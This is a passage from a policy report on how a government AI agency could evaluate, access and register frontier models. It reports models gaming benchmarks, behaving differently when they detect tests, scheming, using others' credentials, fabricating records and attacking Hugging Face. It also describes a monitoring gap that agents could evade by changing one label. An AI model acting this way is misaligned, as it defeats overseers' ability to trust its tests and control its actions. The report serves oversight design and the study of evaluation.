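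OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Even on the lower count, about 23% of the tasks had faults that tend to make correct work fail. The best pass rate had still reached 80.3%, so models had probably passed some of those tasks by guessing what the hidden tests checked for or by finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change records.

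OpenAI has an interest in how these tests score its models, but similar faults turned up in a benchmark that specialists wrote from scratch. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, with research-level problems in its hardest part, Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

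Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues for outside assessors of the government's classified cyber test, and these error rates strengthen her case. Expert reviewers missed this many faults in tests that outsiders could examine, so a secret test written by a small team probably contains some too. The assessors she proposes could check the tasks as well as the verdicts, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

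Tier 4 also shows how quickly a test can become too easy. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a later record of 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and do not count, so the model solved 40 out of 41.

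Some of that rise may come from the corrections, since 19 of the original 50 problems had errors. If every error had caused Epoch AI to reject a right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set. The improvement is still very large, but the two percentages don't show its exact size. And with only one problem left unsolved, the test can no longer distinguish Astra from a better model.

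### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. This is mostly a problem for tests of what a model tends to do, though a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to "scheme", meaning to pursue unintended goals covertly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that recognising a test made them scheme less. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

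*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) later found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar real work, and all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test checked whether agents respect warnings, and the gaps ranged from about 10 to 37 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its belief about the test's purpose did matter. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, compared with 22.8% when they thought they were being tested for resistance to malicious instructions.

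An informal experiment by a LessWrong contributor fits this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

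Newer models are better at spotting tests. They notice simulated tools that give inconsistent replies, invented data, and obstacles that look planted, so a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months.

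This makes a clean result harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release could not settle whether it had.

### The Volkswagen comparison

Car regulators have dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect this procedure from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times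 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Outside researchers found the first evidence of the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit on the road, though they passed in the laboratory, and the researchers published their results in 2014. California's regulator and the EPA then investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update, but the cars still failed when California retested them. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

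The EPA kept its laboratory test and added a less predictable one. That month, it told manufacturers it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably meet in normal use. It did not disclose what those tests would be.

The comparison holds when an agency approves a product based on its behaviour in a fixed, familiar test, and when measuring ordinary use can reveal that the product behaves differently there. It would fit even better if a developer cheated deliberately, by sending testers a safer version than the one it sells or by training a model on the agency's test tasks.

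The Volkswagen comparison fits evaluation awareness less well. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the switch into the software, so investigators could look for it and the company could remove it. A model's habits come from training, and OpenAI found that its models' reasoning about graders and oversight grew during training although nobody had programmed it. A developer may not know about such a disposition and can't remove it by deleting a line of code. Volkswagen's software also recognised only the laboratory procedure, so testing the car on the road was enough to get around it, while a model may pick up clues that the testers never considered. Finally, the EPA was measuring one gas, whereas an AI agency has to judge whether two situations are comparable and whether the model behaved well in each.

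### Joint tests by several governments

Two institutes that test the same model should get similar results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies launched in November 2024 and since renamed, has run three joint exercises relevant to this.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Singapore coordinated the second, in which the members gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. An AI model and humans both graded the answers, and how closely they agreed also varied by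 language. The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

The exercises did more to identify causes of disagreement than to measure its size, so they provide no general margin of error that an agency could apply to a result from abroad. In the second exercise, members mostly worked in their own languages, so a gap between two institutes' results might have come from the model, the translation or the graders. The third focused on testing methods rather than scores.

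In a more useful exercise, each institute would test an identical copy of one model twice, first with its own harness and then with a shared one. If the results differed only in the first round, the harnesses would be the cause. Until someone does this, an agency should repeat the important parts of a foreign test before relying on it.

### Which remedies are worth paying for?

Held-out tasks, which the agency never publishes or shares with developers, protect against leaked answers. Comparing a model's scores on held-out and shared tasks can also help reveal a leak. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in use when GPT-5.4 Pro took the test. The model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, and 20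 tasks are too few to detect anything but a large leak. Testing a model on its developer's servers also makes held-out tasks less secret, because every task is sent there. The agency would need a contract that stops the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, and a steady supply of new ones.

A test made of unsolved problems has no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 open mathematical conjectures and requires proofs that a computer can check, which also removes most disputes over grading. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The cyber equivalent would be to search current software for unknown flaws. This would be realistic, but the agency would have to keep dangerous information secret after each success until someone fixed the flaw.

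The agency can make results comparable at little cost by running every model in the same reference harness. It should use this harness alongside the strongest one it can build, never as a replacement. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, clearly labeled, and an agency could do the same immediately.

Unannounced tests work better against developers than against models. The developer has to hand over the model before release, so the developer knows a review is coming, but it need not know the tasks. After release, the agency can buy access through an ordinary account and check that the public version behaves like the one it tested. This would catch a deliberate switch like Volkswagen's, but it would do less about a model that recognizes from the task itself that it is being tested.

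To know whether its test results can be trusted, the agency needs to compare them with real use. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between the two only because OpenAI has records of its models in real use, and even then the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The agency would need similar data, which mostly exist after release. Replaying real, anonymised conversations with simulated tools is a partial substitute before release, but OpenAI warns that a model may spot inconsistencies in the simulation, according to Infobae. Longer tests would also help. Anthropic argued in November that single prompts and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

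Every report should also state its uncertainty, which includes more than the margin of error from a small number of attempts. METR's usual rule gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excluded both of its other estimates, so a reader who saw only that interval would have been badly misled. The report should give the result under each reasonable harness and scoring rule, and say how many tasks someone has checked for errors.

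Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that one score for one model on one date cannot support a certificate, because models keep changing. They want the regulator to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, and to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

There is a good case for having a regulator check a developer's own tests when the worry is how a model behaves. The developer can watch the model throughout training and in daily work, while outsiders have only a few weeks with it. OpenAI uses auditing agents to search for failures, and Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A regulator could examine whether such searches are thorough and whether anyone acts on the findings. Transluce, a research group, agreed in November to a six-week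 trial of roughly this kind. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will work on site and judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

A developer can have excellent procedures and still produce a dangerous model. Certifying those procedures can also become a paperwork exercise, and it gives the regulator little evidence for an urgent decision about a particular model. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is also a warning, because the EPA let manufacturers run most of the approval tests themselves and checked only a sample.

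An agency needs both snapshot tests and inspection, because they support different claims. A snapshot test can provide strong evidence that a model is able to do something dangerous. If the model completes the attack fairly on a sound task, that result stands regardless of what is later found about the harness or the model's awareness of the test. But the test is poor evidence that a model is safe, because each of the faults described here can hide a danger. A developer that wants the agency to accept a claim of safety should have to open its processes and its records of real use to inspection.

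## How could the agency examine models and company records without exposing them?

Access that lets an agency test a model thoroughly would also help someone steal it. The weights are a complete working copy of the product, training records show how the company made it, and usage logs contain whatever customers typed. Testers sometimes need all three, and a leak of any of them could harm the company, its users or the public.

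An agency with access to every developer would also attract spies. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of having a model stolen, so that an average of 0.1 models are stolen a year. Even if the agency is as secure as each developer, keeping copies of all five models would double that average, because a single break-in would expose them all. The agency can avoid most of this added risk by keeping few copies and testing models where they are already stored.

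### A ladder of access

Two papers set out the main kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) examined what outside researchers needed from developers. Structured access means letting people use a model under controlled conditions without giving them a copy. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that testers with black-box access, who see only inputs and outputs, miss too much. Testers with white-box access can also inspect or change the weights and internal states. This lets them calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, which black-box testers have to guess. Casper and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and internal test results.

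The ladder below combines these ideas with the kinds of access that testers have sought since.

| Access | A question it can settle | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an ordinary user get forbidden help? | The developer sees the agency's test tasks |
| Model without safeguards | What is the most the model can do? | A stolen password gives an attacker an unguarded model |
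| Visible reasoning text | Does the model write that it is being tested, or plan to deceive? | Rivals could use the text to train a copy |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Could someone cheaply train the refusals away? | Testers create a more dangerous version |
| Weights and internal states | Does the model hold abilities or aims that its answers don't show? | Theft of the whole model |
| Training records | Did training reward cheating, or include the test answers? | Loss of trade secrets and personal data |
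| Models used only inside the company | What are the company's own AI agents doing, and would its monitoring catch misbehaviour? | Exposure of the newest models and the defences around them |

An agency should use only as much access as its question requires. An ordinary account is enough to check the public version after release, but some questions require more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to hide them, so the finished version shows none. The paper cites OpenAI's o3, which mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one training run and in more than 20% later. A tester would need versions of the model saved during the run to see that change.

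### What developers granted in 2025 and 2026

Most outside testers still test a single version of the model over a remote connection, according to Charnock and colleagues. Government testers such as CAISI often also get access to models with reduced safeguards.

METR has had more access than most outside evaluators. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report. In March, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026).

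Reviewers given access to a company's records may not see all of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses another Anthropic risk report, which relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence only because of other work with the company.

The best evidence that deep access helps comes from a small trial the same month. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and an agent could have avoided it altogether by changing one software setting to remove the label. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

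OpenAI's first trial was more limited. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

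### Testing on the developer's premises

The simplest way to protect a model is to have testers examine it at the developer's offices. The developer and the agency first agree on the scope. The developer checks the testers' backgrounds and gives them company laptops, a lockable room, and access to only the systems the work requires. Software logs what they do. When they finish, someone screens their notes before anything leaves the building. The European Central Bank inspects banks in a similar way. The bank must provide a secure office, and inspectors can read its systems but not change them.

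These controls protect weights better than ideas. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the room's network lets out one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take almost three years. But a tester could remember a valuable training method and describe it to a rival in a sentence, so agencies also need rules about where testers work next. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period and cite US law, which bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

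Working on site lets the host watch the agency's testers. The host can see which files they open and, if the tests run on its computers, the test tasks as well. The agency should save its most secret tasks for another arrangement.

### A secure enclave that neither side controls

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. It would let a developer keep its weights secret from the agency while the agency keeps its tasks secret from the developer. A test would work like this:

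1. Both sides inspect the testing program and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor loads the program into sealed memory and signs a statement of what it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Each side checks the statement against the fingerprint. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the agency sends its encrypted tasks, with keys that only this enclave can use.
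4. The program runs the model on the tasks and grades the answers.
5. Only the results that both sides agreed to release leave the enclave, which then erases everything else.

This would help prevent the answer leaks that have spoiled public benchmarks. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves, sometimes with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. Whoever physically controls the machine therefore has an advantage, so a neutral data centre would be safer than either side's own.

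Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the developer supplied the same model it sells. The developer should commit to a fingerprint of the weights, and the agency should compare the tested model's answers with those of the public version.

The biggest practical limit is that both sides must agree on the program in advance. An enclave suits a fixed set of automated tests much better than it suits an expert, because experts decide what to try next after reading the last answer.

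### Remote queries and the OpenMined project

Remote queries let the agency ask questions about a company's records and receive only approved answers. Suppose the agency wants to know how often the company's AI agents tried to use passwords that nobody had given them. The company supplies invented records in the same format as the real ones. An agency analyst writes a program and tests it on the invented records, and the company checks that the program would not reveal anything it shouldn't. The company then runs the program on the real records and sends back a count.

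CAISI is studying this approach with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds free software for it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced their research agreement on 27 March. They aim to find ways to test AI when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that they plan to use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it.

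No results from a pilot appear to be public. The announcement says the work will inform voluntary standards and gives one example, measuring how AI affects workers' productivity. That differs considerably from testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, so a new agency should treat the project as research and not plan its first reviews around it.

Even approved answers can reveal private information. If an analyst asks how many of a firm's employees discussed their health with a chatbot, then asks again leaving one person out, the difference shows whether that person did. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. For a count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy, and the *ε* values of successive questions add up. If the agency divides a total *ε* of 1 equally among 100 questions,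 each gets 0.01, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of about 141.

That hardly matters for a count of 40,000, but it makes a count of 50 useless. The agency will often be looking for rare events, and it will need people who can read the actual records of those events under the protections of an on-site visit.

Remote queries also depend on the company to supply complete records. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and request a fuller set of transcripts. They could see gaps because they had enough context to know what was missing. An analyst who receives only totals would lack that context.

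### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them employee-level access. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control.

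The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. But explaining a risk may require the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model.

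Anthropic has since come closer to its promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

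Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator it chose, fits this standard poorly. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic gives newer evaluators narrower access, and those on its lowest tier need its approval to publish.

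METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A public agency with secure storage could receive the unredacted report and check the conclusions.

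OpenAI announced four safety partners on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, they can see versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will send six people for four months to judge whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

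Transluce's staff can read the unedited reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about internal models. Transluce says this access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves the team and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

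Critics accept that the partners are good but object to the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

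Under one of its terms, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo proves it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but an employee's warning about something with no written record may never reach the public. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

Changing who pays would not remove this dependence. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that such capture is most likely while companies can choose whether to have evaluators, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. He also suggests rotating evaluators, though he expects some blind spots to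 remain.

### How resident nuclear inspectors differ

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Charnock and colleagues cite the regulation that governs their access, section 50.70 of the NRC's rules, as a precedent for AI. Once resident inspectors have identified themselves and met the security and safety requirements, the plant must give them the same immediate access as a regular employee. It must also provide rent-free office space where nobody can watch or overhear them. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

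The inspectors work for the NRC and have traditionally reported to its regional offices, so a plant manager cannot shorten their visit or edit their findings. NRC policy has limited inspectors to about seven years at one site to keep them from becoming too close to the people they oversee.

METR's day-to-day access at Anthropic resembles these arrangements, but its legal position is very different because it depends on Anthropic's invitation, which the NRC's inspectors do not need from the companies they inspect. OpenAI's pilots resemble these arrangements even less, since the company chooses the topics, the people and the interviews.

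Confidentiality is also easier to protect in nuclear inspection. An inspector at a reactor checks equipment against a licence and sees little that a rival plant could exploit, while an evaluator at an AI company may see a method worth billions of dollars. An AI agency should therefore copy the NRC's right of entry and reporting line, but add tighter limits on inspectors' notes and future jobs. An inspector rotated straight from one AI developer to another could carry secrets between them. A period at headquarters between postings would reduce that risk.

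Even inspectors stationed permanently at a site can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the site, and the US Government Accountability Office later concluded that the NRC should have caught it.

### Power to compel access

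The EU has the clearest legal power to examine AI models. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow the EU AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. The Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to check compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks the fines described earlier.

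These articles give the EU AI Office no right to station people permanently inside a company. They also don't name weights or saved training versions, so a developer could dispute whether "other technical means" covers them. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so models that a company uses only for its own research are harder to reach. Access may therefore be weakest at the top of the ladder, where testers found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring.

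The United States relies on contracts that either side can end. The terms can also change with the government. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the White House's AI plan. Contracts are quick to set up and can cover almost anything the parties agree on, but they are weakest when a developer has something to hide.

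State laws require some disclosure. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, neither law places the state's own testers inside a company.

A federal law could give the agency a right of entry like the NRC's. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally requires workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, with an exception for industries that have a long history of close regulation. AI has no such history, so the law should provide a fast way to get a warrant. It should also start from the rule Charnock and colleagues recommend for voluntary assessments, that evaluators get what they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. If the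 company refused, the agency could appeal to a court, whereas an embedded evaluator can now appeal only to the company's executives or board.

In exchange, developers would need protection against disclosure by the agency. US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the freedom of information law exempts confidential business information. Private evaluators who work for the agency would need equivalent duties in their contracts, because a court can order them to hand over what they collect. Limiting what they take away from the developer's premises would also limit what a court could demand or a spy could steal.

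## What would a register of AI models and developers record?

An agency can ask for access only to models it knows about. A register is an official record of which developers exist, what they have built and whom to call about it. Testing cannot provide this information. If a hospital found an AI agent moving through its computer network, officials would need a list of the companies whose models could do this, with a phone number for each that someone answers at night.

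A developer's filing can also include facts that a tester would not discover by using the model. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to give the British government written reports as well as early access to models. The reports would cover tests that officials could not run themselves and figures that users never see, such as training compute. They would also arrive earlier, ideally one at least a month before training began and another a month before release.

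### The 2024 design

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest early design of a register. A developer would file with a national government agency before letting the public use a model, and would mostly submit information it already had. The agency would not judge whether the model was safe enough to release.

A model would qualify if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or if it used at least 10^12 parameters (weights) at once while running. A specialised model would qualify at 10^23 FLOP if its training data came mainly from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it had a demonstrated ability to make work in such a field easier. McKernon and colleagues chose these figures to exclude every model released before 2024, and expected governments to keep revising them.

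To limit paperwork, developers could group similar versions into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or score on a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Developers would check every entry twice a year. A version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

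Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business using a model large enough to require registration would have to check that the model was registered, or risk a fine. Businesses would therefore need a public, searchable list with a number for each model, though most of the other information would stay confidential. Developers who failed to file could also be fined a share of their turnover.

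The table shows a possible entry for an invented model, Heron 3. The entry follows the 2024 design with a few additions, including a field for safeguards.

| Field | Entry | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | FM-0214, version 3.0; on sale since 4 March 2027 | Everything |
| Developer | Larkfield AI, a private company, with its registered address | Everything |
| Purpose | General assistant for text and code; can also find software flaws | Everything |
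| Release terms | Paid app and remote connection; Larkfield keeps the weights | Everything |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of it after initial training | Only that it exceeds 10^26 |
| Size | 4 trillion parameters, with 500 billion active at a time | Nothing |
| Training data | 60 trillion tokens of text, code and images | Types of data |
| Evaluations | Finished a cyber range in 2 of 10 attempts, at 100 million tokens each; no biology trial with novices | Summary, including what Larkfield did not test |
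| Safeguards | Filters on weapons and hacking requests; specialists got past them in nine hours | Description and time, but not the method |
| Security | Level claimed for protecting the weights | Nothing |
| Monitoring policy | Software scans conversations; staff review an account after three warnings | Summary |
| Incident contact | Duty officer and two deputies, with phone numbers | A general address for reports |
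| Last confirmed | 1 September 2027 | Everything |

The last column separates information customers need to check a model from information that would help someone copy or attack it. McKernon and colleagues would accept compute and parameter counts accurate to within 10%, and token counts to within 5%. They would not ask where the training data came from or whether it was under copyright, because they expected developers to oppose the whole register if they did.

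### Registers in New York, the EU, China and California

The United States briefly had a federal version. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting them every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York has since gone further than any other state.

| Register | What it covers | What it collects | Evidence of use |
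|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, owners and three contacts | Portal opened in November 2026 |
| EU high-risk database | AI systems for sensitive uses, such as policing, education and migration | Mainly contact details and basic facts about the system | Little to judge before the postponed duties apply |
| China's filings | Algorithms that could sway public opinion, and generative AI services | Provider, field of use and a self-assessment | 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 |

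New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. A private company must name everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. The filing must be renewed every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the facts change materially. The state publishes the list of developers without their contact details.

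This register lists companies, so to see which models exist, officials have to combine it with the reports that developers must publish when they release a new or substantially modified model. It also omits a well-funded start-up that has trained a huge model but earns little, although that company would still have to publish a basic report on each release and report serious incidents.

The specific penalty for missing filings is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's document duties, and the ban on operating could matter more than either penalty. But a spokesperson declined to give details when reporters asked how the state would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

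The EU database covers particular uses of AI, so it might include a recruitment tool but not the general-purpose model the tool is built on. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The nearest equivalent for the most capable general-purpose models is a separate requirement that developers notify the Commission when a model meets the test for systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of those models.

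China has the most experience with such registers. Its rules date from 2021, and McKernon and colleagues describe their main purpose as managing the effect of AI on public opinion. The count of 302 services, which comes from China's internet regulator, shows that a government can run a large register, but it doesn't show that the filings made anything safer.

California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would make auditors enrol with the state before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and would let anyone report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. A national agency could enrol evaluators in the same way and record who owns each one and which developers pay it. Those records would include ties such as those between Anthropic and Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty.

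### Four hard cases

Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and offer the result. New York counts someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or meant to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model with a thousandth of that compute appears to fall outside the law. The 2024 design counts all the compute behind a model, so the fine-tuned copy would qualify, but the design does not settle whether the original developer or the small firm should file. The small firm is the better choice because only it knows what it changed. A short entry would be enough, giving the parent model's number, the purpose of the extra training and whether anyone retested the safeguards. Requiring this from every hobbyist would produce too many entries, so the duty should start when someone sells access or serves many users.

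The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues would not require a company to register a model it used only internally. They accepted that such a model could cause harm, but thought registering models before release would require much more government capacity. The case for earlier registration is stronger now, because one of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face was internal. New York requires large developers to send confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so a model that staff began using on 1 January might not appear in a summary until 30 April. A national register should require a brief entry when a company first gives an internal model wide access to its systems.

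Some products combine several models. A coding assistant, for example, might send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to another company's frontier model. The product's maker could check that each model was registered, but nobody may have tested them together. A full entry for every such product would be excessive. Makers would only need to keep a dated list of the model numbers and versions they use, which the agency could demand after an incident. Even with the list, working out which model was at fault could take time.

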